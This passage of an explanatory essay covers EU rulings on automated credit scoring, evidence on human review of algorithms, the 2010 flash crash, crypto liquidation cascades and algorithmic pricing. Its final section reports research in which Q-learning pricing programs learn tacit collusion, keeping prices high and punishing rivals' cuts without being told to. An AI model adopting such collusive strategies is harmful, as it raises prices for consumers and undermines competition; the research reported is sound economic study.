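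The Court located the decision in the step that settles the outcome, regardless of who signs the letter. This seems right, and such a refusal is also a displacement of decisions. But MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the effect of a score depends mainly on how lenders use it. The same score could be a decision when one lender follows it almost automatically, and perhaps only information when another weighs it against other evidence. This makes the test awkward for the agency, which may not know which kind of lender it is supplying, and the judgment does not define "strongly".

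The ruling also left OQ's own case open, because the Wiesbaden court still had to determine whether German law validly authorises the scoring. The court had serious doubts, since the German provision regulates how companies use a score but not how an agency produces one. If the provision does not validly authorise the scoring, SCHUFA cannot rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

### What explanation a person can demand

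A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed this problem in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. A mobile operator refused the contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led the operator to refuse her.

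A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought that CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have had to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the program used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For instance, an agency could say that she would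 have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

Such an explanation helps someone contest a refusal or get a better result next time. It is much less useful for checking whether the agency is telling the truth, which was a real worry in CK's case. The Court left part of that checking to the authorities. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access where a trade secret was at stake, and the Court ruled that such a blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR.

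Neither woman got a quick remedy. An Austrian federal court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and the CJEU answered more than five years later. This was Wiener's problem of late criticism on a scale of years, because the courts were still deciding what the agency had to disclose about the calculation long after it was finished.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

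In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new wording would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with rules on when companies may take them. It would also have allowed a company to call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The second change could matter a great deal for loans, because a bank employee can nearly always assess an application, only more slowly. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal gave up a prohibition with limited exceptions.

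The member states, which negotiate such laws in the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text appeared to drop them. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament would begin only once the Parliament had agreed its own position. Until the Council and Parliament agree, the existing Article 22 and the two judgments remain in force. Coverage of the October text concentrated on cookies, research and incident reporting, so it is less certain that every part of the Article 22 change has been dropped for good.

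### Do reviewers correct the software?

The article's main remedy is a person who can intervene. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. This remedy works only if the person notices when the software is wrong. Reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice without checking it, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject the advice even when it is good.

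The largest direct test comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. Their conference version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design in three steps.

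1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. To measure their work, the researchers had them add up numbers for five minutes. To measure their trustworthiness, they lent each applicant 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300. The applicant could return any amount, including nothing.
2. The researchers trained models on these results to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.
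3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no advice, some had the fair model's and some the generic model's. They earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had worked or how much that applicant had repaid.

The professionals could see the grade that the model gave each characteristic, and the researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This group still followed its model's advice about as much as the group with the fair model followed its own. If human review worked as lawmakers hope, the warned group should have followed its model less than the other group did.

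| Advice | Professionals | Choices by gender | Choices by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | 474 | Bias against men disappeared | Bias not reduced |
| Generic model | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic model's recommendations strongly favoured men, and the professionals who used it went from favouring women to favouring men. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, though, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, close to chance, which Gaudeul and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion. But a small influence is enough to produce discrimination if it always goes in the same direction. Over 10,000 choices, a shift from 50 to 55 percent changes 500 results, and none of those choices has to look odd to the person who made it.

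The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, about as much with a model as without one. The human and machine biases did not cancel out. In interviews with 13 participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

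The experiment provides weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes than about discrimination. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model, so those who resisted the generic model's bias were correcting advice that was unfair but, on average, good for their pay. That may be realistic for a bank, where a discriminatory score can still be profitable. The stakes were also a few euros, and nobody had to face a rejected applicant.

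Ben Green and Yiling Chen measured accuracy directly in an earlier experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They asked people recruited online to predict whether borrowers would repay and whether criminal defendants would cause trouble before trial, with the help of a computed risk estimate. Some ways of presenting the estimate improved the predictions. However it was presented, participants could not judge well how accurate the estimate or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the estimate more when it performed better. Trained loan officers might do better than these lay people, although the results for professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study give limited reason to expect this.

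### Green's case against oversight duties

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He objected that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask, and that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems by assuming people can. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the people who bought or built the system.

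He proposed to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process. A supervisor could demand the same evidence from a private bank for its scoring model, without requiring public approval.

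Green's first objection is an empirical claim, and the second depends on it. The second also holds only if the oversight duty affects whether an organisation adopts the system. If a bank would use the scores anyway, an employee who catches one error in twenty is better than none, provided that the bank doesn't treat her presence as a reason to skip other checks, but if regulators permit the scores only because she is there, her failure to catch most errors undermines the justification for permitting them. SCHUFA's defence shows how easily responsibility can shift in this way, because the agency said that lenders made the decisions, regardless of what lenders actually did with the scores.

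### When review catches errors

Reviewers do sometimes catch errors, including in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had corrupted some of the inputs, so the program sometimes showed the wrong score. The researchers recalculated the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

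This is good evidence that people don't simply accept whatever a computer recommends. However, the hotline staff had an important advantage because they had the details of the report as well as the score, so they could judge the risk for themselves.

How an organisation prepares its reviewers also seems to matter. In *Check the Box!* (2023), Cordula Kupfer and colleagues had people select job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those who had learned that the system could make errors checked its advice more thoroughly, while those reminded of their own responsibility did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants. Oversight laws, however, do more to assign responsibility than to inform reviewers about where a system tends to go wrong. A warning isn't always enough, though. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study knew that the generic model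 might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as much as others followed the fair one.

A lender's employee is usually in a worse position than the hotline staff. If she has only SCHUFA's number and the application form, she cannot tell whether the number rests on a wrong entry of the kind OQ complained about. SCHUFA holds that information, and it told OQ that the details were secret. Authority to override the score does not help her recognise when she should. For that, she would need to see the main factors behind the score, have time to question the applicant, and find out later whether the loans she approved were repaid.

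A reviewer looking at one application at a time could not detect the kind of bias that the Joint Research Centre found, because it shows up only across many decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor the combined results of people and software, instead of testing only the software and trusting the reviewer with the rest. For a bank, that would mean regularly comparing refusals and repayments across groups of applicants, including cases where an employee overrode the score. A bank has time to investigate problems because it can suspend a scoring model for a week.

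## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5 percent in roughly five minutes and regained most of that loss by three o'clock. Programs reacting to one another's orders did much of the trading, and the fall was over before the people running them could work out what was happening. The event, known as the flash crash, is probably the best-documented case of emergent behaviour in a financial market.

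The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took nearly five months to reconstruct the crash. They released preliminary findings on 18 May and the full report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints most of the full report's summary, with times to the second.

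### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would push the price down further than usual.

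At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it held. Officials identified the company to the New York Times as Waddell & Reed. The bank Barclays had supplied the program, but the fund set it to aim for 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The last time the fund sold this many contracts, staff entered some of the orders by hand and used several programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 took more than five hours. This time people still decided to sell, but they left the pace to the program's rule, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

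The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions. They accumulated about 3,300 E-mini contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them aggressively. Other firms bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares at the same time, which pushed share prices down too. The E-mini lost about 3 percent in those four minutes.

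With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began selling to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in about the same interval, and by 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

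At that second an automatic rule at the CME halted E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares fared worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had systems that paused when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the risk. They had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges might later cancel trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered to trade fewer shares or withdrew altogether. Sell orders kept arriving, including orders from small investors that falling prices triggered automatically. In some shares the only remaining bids were stub quotes, which are placeholders at absurd prices that firms post to meet a duty to quote at all times. A few shares therefore sold for a penny, while others sold for $100,000.

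The fall and recovery show up in preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), measured from the previous day's close:

| Time | E-mini | Dow Jones Industrial Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | −1.78% | −1.51% |
| 2:40 | −4.43% | −3.91% |
| 2:45–2:47 | −9.18% | −9.16% |
| 3:00 | −5.12% | −5.00% |
| 4:00 | −3.48% | −3.26% |

More than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, were at prices at least 60 percent above or below it. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all of these trades, but an investor whose shares had sold at half their 2:40 price was still bound by the sale.

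The trading halt blocked the E-mini's fall, which makes it a rough test of whether the market had an aim of its own. The E-mini's price rose afterwards. Some shares kept falling because their buyers had left, and they recovered once the buyers returned. Neither pattern looks like a network working to bring prices down.

### How resale can speed up a seller

The fund's program set its selling speed by trading volume, which counts a contract again each time a trader resells it. Resales could therefore make the program sell faster, which gave other traders more contracts to resell.

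Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and the seller sells 9 percent of the previous minute's total. Let *k* be the number of times each of its contracts changes hands within a minute, counting the original sale. The total volume V then follows V<sub>t+1</sub> = 10,000 + 0.09 × *k* × V<sub>t</sub>, and the seller's sales go like this:

| Minute | No resale (*k* = 1) | Some resale (*k* = 6) | Rapid resale (*k* = 15) |
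|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 8,959 |

In the middle column, the seller's pace levels off at about 1,960 contracts a minute. In the last column, it grows without limit, although the seller has no more reason to hurry than before. The difference depends on 0.09 × *k*, the average number of further trades that each trade sets off, which is called the branching ratio. The pace levels off when this ratio is below 1 and grows without limit when it is above 1, which here takes a little over 11 changes of hands a minute. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) estimated the equivalent ratio for E-mini price changes from 1998 to 2010, to separate changes set off by earlier changes from those that came from outside.

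*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) bases a similar formula on the 2010 crash but also includes the effect on the stock market. In its account, market makers who are uneasy about holding so many contracts on a volatile day protect themselves by selling a basket of shares, which passes some of the pressure to the stock exchanges at every step.

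The program did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt, or some 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, at roughly 7,000 a minute. But prices were rising by then. The loop can explain how fast the program sold, but that speed alone cannot explain the crash, because the market absorbed much faster selling once buyers had returned.

Before the halt, far too few buyers wanted to hold E-minis. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to get out sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to hold them bought only about 50,000. High-frequency traders, as a group, seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they could absorb only about a tenth of the difference. They resold the rest, and their trading made the market look busier than it was. *Self-organised criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) notes that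 a slower program will respond by selling more if it treats volume as a sign of willing buyers.

Each trader may have a reason to pass contracts back and forth. *A market impact game under transient price impact* (2013) models two traders who each trade back and forth to stop the other from predicting and exploiting their orders. In the model, trading more often raises both traders' costs because it also gives each more chances to exploit the other. Similarly, when banks hold back payments to save liquidity, each acts sensibly but all end up worse off.

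### The dispute over causes

The regulators blamed the automated sale for starting the collapse and its interaction with other trading programs for driving away buyers. They did not claim that any program had malfunctioned. "The algorithms operated as programmed," CFTC Commissioner O'Malia said in remarks carried by the financial news site Opalesque. Samuel could have used this as evidence that machines put out only what people put in. That is true of each program separately, but the fund's program still drove down the price of what the fund was selling.

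The high-frequency traders' part is harder to determine. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examines detailed records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. The 2014 version concludes that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by "demanding immediacy" ahead of others. When the buy orders at the current price are nearly used up, a fast program can sell to the last of them, and slower sellers must then accept a lower price. A later abstract by Kirilenko and colleagues says that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. However, their habit of holding almost no contracts is harmless only while someone else is willing to hold the contracts.

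In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a day trader in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he intends to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of supply and demand. Programs that read the order book are an obvious target because they react to the orders but have no information about the intention behind them. According to the futures industry body FIA (2015), the authorities said that Sarao had spoofed over five years, using modified commercial software and orders entered by hand, and had contributed to the crash.

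Sarao later admitted the allegations in the CFTC's civil complaint, according to a CFTC release, and the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* puts his admitted gains at at least $12.8 million. The original charges carried up to 380 years in prison, but in January 2020 a judge in Chicago gave him a year of home detention because he had helped the government find other cheats and had already spent four months in a London jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his bogus trades "may have contributed" to the crash. This caution seems right. Sarao's admission is good evidence of what he did, but he could not have known how much his orders moved the market that afternoon. He also spoofed for years without setting off another crash of this size, so his orders were at most one pressure among several.

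Another explanation is that arbitrage between trading venues broke down. The same US share trades on many venues, and arbitrage programs normally keep its prices equal by buying where the price is lower and selling where it is higher. If they stop, a seller on one venue can reach only the buyers there. Menkveld and Yueshen present evidence for this explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they write that prices diverged across venues just before the crash, and that the first stocks in which this happened were also the first to crash. They call the evidence suggestive. The order of events doesn't prove the cause, since frightened traders might have withdrawn from the weakest stocks first, causing their prices both to diverge and to fall.

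Bad data may have contributed to the withdrawal. The market-data firm Nanex blamed a flood of quotes and delays in the New York Stock Exchange's quotation system, along with the Greek news and the futures sale. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) notes that several high-frequency firms stopped trading because they no longer trusted their data. A program with stale prices, like Wiener's patient with ataxia, lacks reliable feedback. Shutting it off is sensible for its owner but removes a buyer from the market.

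These accounts conflict less than their writers sometimes suggest, because explaining the crash requires both a large sale and a lack of buyers. The regulators' own figures are evidence against blaming the fund alone, since it accounted for less than half of the net selling by long-term investors before the halt. If one choice mattered most, it was probably running the program without a price limit, because a limit would have stopped the sale as buyers disappeared.

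### Price jumps in under a second

The flash crash took minutes, but much shorter crashes were already common in single stocks. The physicist Neil Johnson and co-authors counted 18,520 such crashes and upward spikes between 2006 and 2011, an average of more than a dozen per trading day. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. Their work first appeared as a preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), and was published in 2013.

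These jumps became especially frequent at durations shorter than about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. Johnson and co-authors say that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in danger. They infer that the market passes abruptly from a phase in which people and machines trade together to an "all-machine phase" with its own ecology of competing programs, which behaves differently because people are too slow to take part.

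These jumps were too brief for anyone to intervene, but their brevity doesn't establish that an ecology produced them. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes them mainly to US order-routing rules. The rules normally bar an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere, but they protect only the best quote on each exchange. A trader in a hurry can send an intermarket sweep order, which takes the best quote on every exchange and then works through the remaining orders on one of them, even if better prices remain on the others.

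Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at each of eleven prices from $20.00 down to $19.80, two cents apart. Exchange B has a buyer for 100 shares at $20.00 and another for 1,000 at $19.99. A trader who wants to sell 1,200 shares could get at least $19.99 for each. If she sells only 100 shares at the best price on B and sends the other 1,100 to A, the price on A ticks down ten times and falls 1 percent within milliseconds. This counts as a crash by Johnson's definition, yet a single order caused it and no other program had to react.

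The routing explanation seems better for many of these events, because it relies on a known rule and analysts can check it against the type of order behind the trades, though it need not explain all of them. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared such events across several years and found that liquidity played the dominant role in how they emerged. A thin order book makes prices jump under either explanation, whether the orders come from one hurried seller or from many programs at once.

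Fast traders can steady the market during a crash or make matters worse, depending on their strategy. *When Finance Meets Physics* describes market making, which means buying when others want to sell and selling when they want to buy, as negative feedback that dampens price moves. Momentum trading, which means buying what rises and selling what falls, is positive feedback that amplifies them. On 6 May, fast traders in the stock market were net sellers as prices fell, like most other participants. Some then stopped trading, while others continued.

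*Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulated a market with and without fast traders, a comparison nobody can make in a real market. When fast and slow traders shared the market, prices repeatedly fell by at least 5 percent and then recovered within half an hour. With slow traders alone, this never happened and prices were less volatile. But the designers of a simulation write the rules its fast traders follow, so the result is stronger evidence that speed can cause crashes under plausible rules than that it caused the crash of 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues studied real trades, so their finding that fast traders contributed to the crash but did not start it is the more reliable guide.

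### Circuit breakers and limits on orders

The five-second halt is the circuit breaker's best-known success. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the halt gave participants time to enter, change or cancel orders and led to the rally. The company has an interest in saying so, but the E-mini started to recover within moments of the restart, which supports its claim. Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why prices are falling, so human oversight worked here because people at the exchange had decided beforehand what kind of fall should stop the market.

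The pauses inside trading firms were based on the same idea as the CME's halt but had a much worse result. Each pause was reasonable for the firm, which did not want its programs buying at prices that might be wrong. But a firm's pause removed only its own orders, so sellers kept selling to fewer and fewer buyers, whereas the CME's halt stopped both buyers and sellers and then let them return together.

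CME's later version, Velocity Logic, keeps the short pause. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) explains that customers can still submit, change and cancel orders during the pause, and that matching also pauses automatically in the associated options. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes another, slower mechanism, a series of price limits around a reference price, usually the previous settlement. When the market reaches one limit, trading pauses, and then the next limit applies.

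The SEC responded within weeks by announcing circuit breakers for every share in the S&P 500. Exchanges later adopted price bands for individual shares and a 15-minute halt of the whole market after a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500. Falls in the index triggered the market-wide halt four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and trading resumed each time. On 24 August 2015, the price bands set off nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Arbitrageurs cannot easily price such a fund while some of the shares it holds are not trading, so a pause in one security can remove buyers from another.

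Pre-trade limits act earlier, in a broker's own systems, by rejecting an order before it reaches the exchange if, for instance, it is too large, too far from the market price or beyond the customer's credit. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring them. Such limits are meant to catch failures like the one at the broker Knight Capital in August 2012, when faulty software sent out millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Knight's controls did not stop the orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Pre-trade limits would probably have done little on 6 May 2010, because the fund could afford its sale and its program sent the orders in small pieces, which may each have looked normal.

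Limits also cannot supply buyers. According to CME Group's *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth*, standing E-mini orders in the mid-morning fell by about 27 percent by 31 March 2025, compared with the week before, and by a further 68 percent by 7 April, as markets reacted to US tariffs. The total fall was roughly three quarters, compared with 55 percent between the early morning and 2:30 p.m. on the day of the flash crash. Sudden crashes have also continued since 2010. INSEAD Knowledge mentions several in 2019, and one in 2013 after hackers used a news agency's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House.

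### The cryptocurrency liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges trade around the clock and have no shared trading halt like the one for US shares. On 10 October 2025 the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese goods. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that exchanges then closed more than $19 billion of positions built on borrowed money within 24 hours, the largest such closure in these markets' history, and that Bitcoin fell 18 percent from its record high.

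Most of this happened in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Centralised exchanges handled about $58.5 trillion of these contracts in 2024, more than three times the trade in the currencies themselves, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026). Traders deposit only a fraction of a contract's value, called margin. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position loses all of it if the price falls by 10 percent. Any further loss would fall on the exchange, so its software forcibly closes, or liquidates, the position before that point. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges rely on liquidations to keep their assets above what they owe traders.

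A forced sale lowers the price, which may trigger another forced sale. Suppose the price starts at 100, software will liquidate three traders' positions at 92, 90 and 88, and each forced sale lowers the price by 2. If news takes the price to 92, the first sale takes it to 90, the second to 88 and the third to 86, so a fall of 8 percent becomes one of 14 percent. If each sale lowered the price by only 1, the chain would stop at 91. The fund's program in 2010 was dangerous because it sold regardless of the price, whereas liquidation software sells because the price has fallen.

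*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the October chain to 20:50 UTC and describes its branching as subcritical, meaning that each liquidation triggered fewer than one more on average. Such a chain dies out unless something keeps driving it, but it can first enlarge the original shock a good deal. At a branching ratio of 0.8, for example, each liquidation that the news caused directly would lead to four more on average.

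Many exchanges turn to automatic deleveraging when they cannot find buyers for a liquidated position at a price that covers the loss. The software closes the positions of traders who are winning on the other side, whether or not they want to get out. This can stop losses from reaching the exchange without another sale on the open market. But a winning trader may have held her position to protect against a loss elsewhere, and she loses this protection when she most needs it. On the exchange Hyperliquid, such closures came to about $2.05 billion that day, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). They were concentrated in the five minutes from 21:16 UTC, half an hour after the chain began, and a trader asked to consent to each closure could hardly have kept up.

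A warning signal might have given people more time, but the most obvious one is unreliable. Some complex systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances before they change abruptly. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* reports traces of this slowing in prices before five of seven large cryptocurrency cascades. The exceptions were in February and October 2025, and both followed tariff news. A circuit breaker that relied on this signal would have missed the October cascade, the largest liquidation on record. The signal did appear before a third cascade that followed tariff news, in April 2025, so the suddenness of outside shocks may not explain the exceptions.

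Outsiders also know less about the October chain than investigators eventually learned about the flash crash. Hyperliquid publishes its liquidation rules and a record of what its software did, but Binance, another exchange where automatic deleveraging reportedly occurred, no longer publishes files of individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which relies on Binance data, therefore had to infer the forced sales from changes in open positions and trading. The US regulators of 2010 could interview the trading firms and follow orders across markets, and they still took until September to explain the May crash.

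## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

A feedback loop between trading programs can move prices within seconds. In a much slower loop, two booksellers' programs raised the price of a biology book on Amazon to $23,698,655.93 in April 2011. Their rules were so simple that a customer worked them out from the listings. Programs that learn their own pricing rules are harder to detect, because the high prices they reach can look ordinary.

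### The $23.7 million book

Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist, describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) how a researcher in his laboratory went to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for over $1.7 million each. Eisen kept reloading the page until he saw the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

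Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. A $100 book would pass $23 million in 52 rounds, or a little over seven weeks at one round a day. Eisen didn't see where the spiral began, but applying the rule for ten rounds to the first prices he recorded leads almost exactly to the peak.

The Register (2011) reported that Amazon let outside sellers use programs that took other sellers' prices into account. Each of these two rules made some sense alone. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a few cents. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and meant to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. Both prices rose because the product of the two factors was above 1. If bordeebook had charged only 0.1 percent more than profnath, the product would have been slightly below 1 and both prices would have drifted down.

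The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, apparently because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Bordeebook's program applied the same multiplier as before, and nothing in the loop acted to return the price to the millions. The behaviour emerged without any learning or aim. Either seller could have stopped the rise in a minute, and a simple price ceiling would have done so automatically.

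### How a program learns a price

By 2015, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of Amazon's best-selling items had automated their prices, according to research cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Calvano and colleagues asked whether programs that learn by trial and error would learn to collude. Economists define collusion as a scheme in which firms keep prices high while their rivals do and punish a price cut with cuts of their own, which makes undercutting unprofitable. High prices alone don't count as collusion. Collusion is tacit when firms arrive at such a scheme just by watching each other's prices, rather than by talking, as members of a cartel do.

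Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms that sell similar products at a cost of 1 per unit and choose new prices at the same moment in every period. Two benchmarks matter. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, the two firms together earn as much as possible. Their demand formula gives these profits per period:

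| Situation | Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Monopoly prices | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

Firm A earns more by undercutting firm B, but only until B reacts. If B then cuts its own price for long enough, A earns less overall than if it had kept its price unchanged.

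The programs used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet, which here means each of the 225 possible pairs of prices in the previous period. The columns are the 15 prices it can charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of all the profit, present and future, that would follow from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program corrects the one cell it has just used. It keeps most of the old estimate and mixes in the profit it has just earned, plus the discounted value of the best choice in the new situation:

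Q<sub>t+1</sub>(s, a) = (1 − α) Q<sub>t</sub>(s, a) + α [π<sub>t</sub> + δ max<sub>a′</sub> Q<sub>t</sub>(s′, a′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price charged, π the profit earned and *s′* the situation that follows. The learning rate α sets the weight given to new experience, and the discount factor δ sets the weight given to future profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and a cell holds 5.00. If the program earns 0.30 and the highest value in the row for *s′* is 5.20, the cell's new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04.

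A program that always picked the price that looked best would never learn how well the others work. These programs therefore choose prices at random at first, then do so less and less often. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, about 2 percent of choices are still random after a million periods.

To measure the outcome, they compared the average profit per firm, π̄, with the competitive profit π<sup>N</sup> and the monopoly profit π<sup>M</sup>:

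Δ = (π̄ − π<sup>N</sup>) / (π<sup>M</sup> − π<sup>N</sup>)

Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. With the profits in the table, if each firm earns 0.320, Δ is 0.097 / 0.114, or about 0.85.

The programs learned to charge high prices in nearly every setting. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each, and average Δ ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the setting they studied closely, it was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. It stayed at 71 percent even when one of two firms could produce at a quarter of the other's cost. Nobody had programmed them to collude, and they exchanged nothing except prices.

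### What happens after a price cut

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study in which Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learning programs choose how much to produce. Programs with no memory of past choices restricted output, and so raised prices, even more than programs with memory. A program without memory cannot punish a rival for having produced more, so those high prices look more like a failure to learn than a strategy.

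To tell the two apart, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price in response by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The first program also kept its price low for a while, as if it had expected the response. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was profitable in fewer than one case in twenty.

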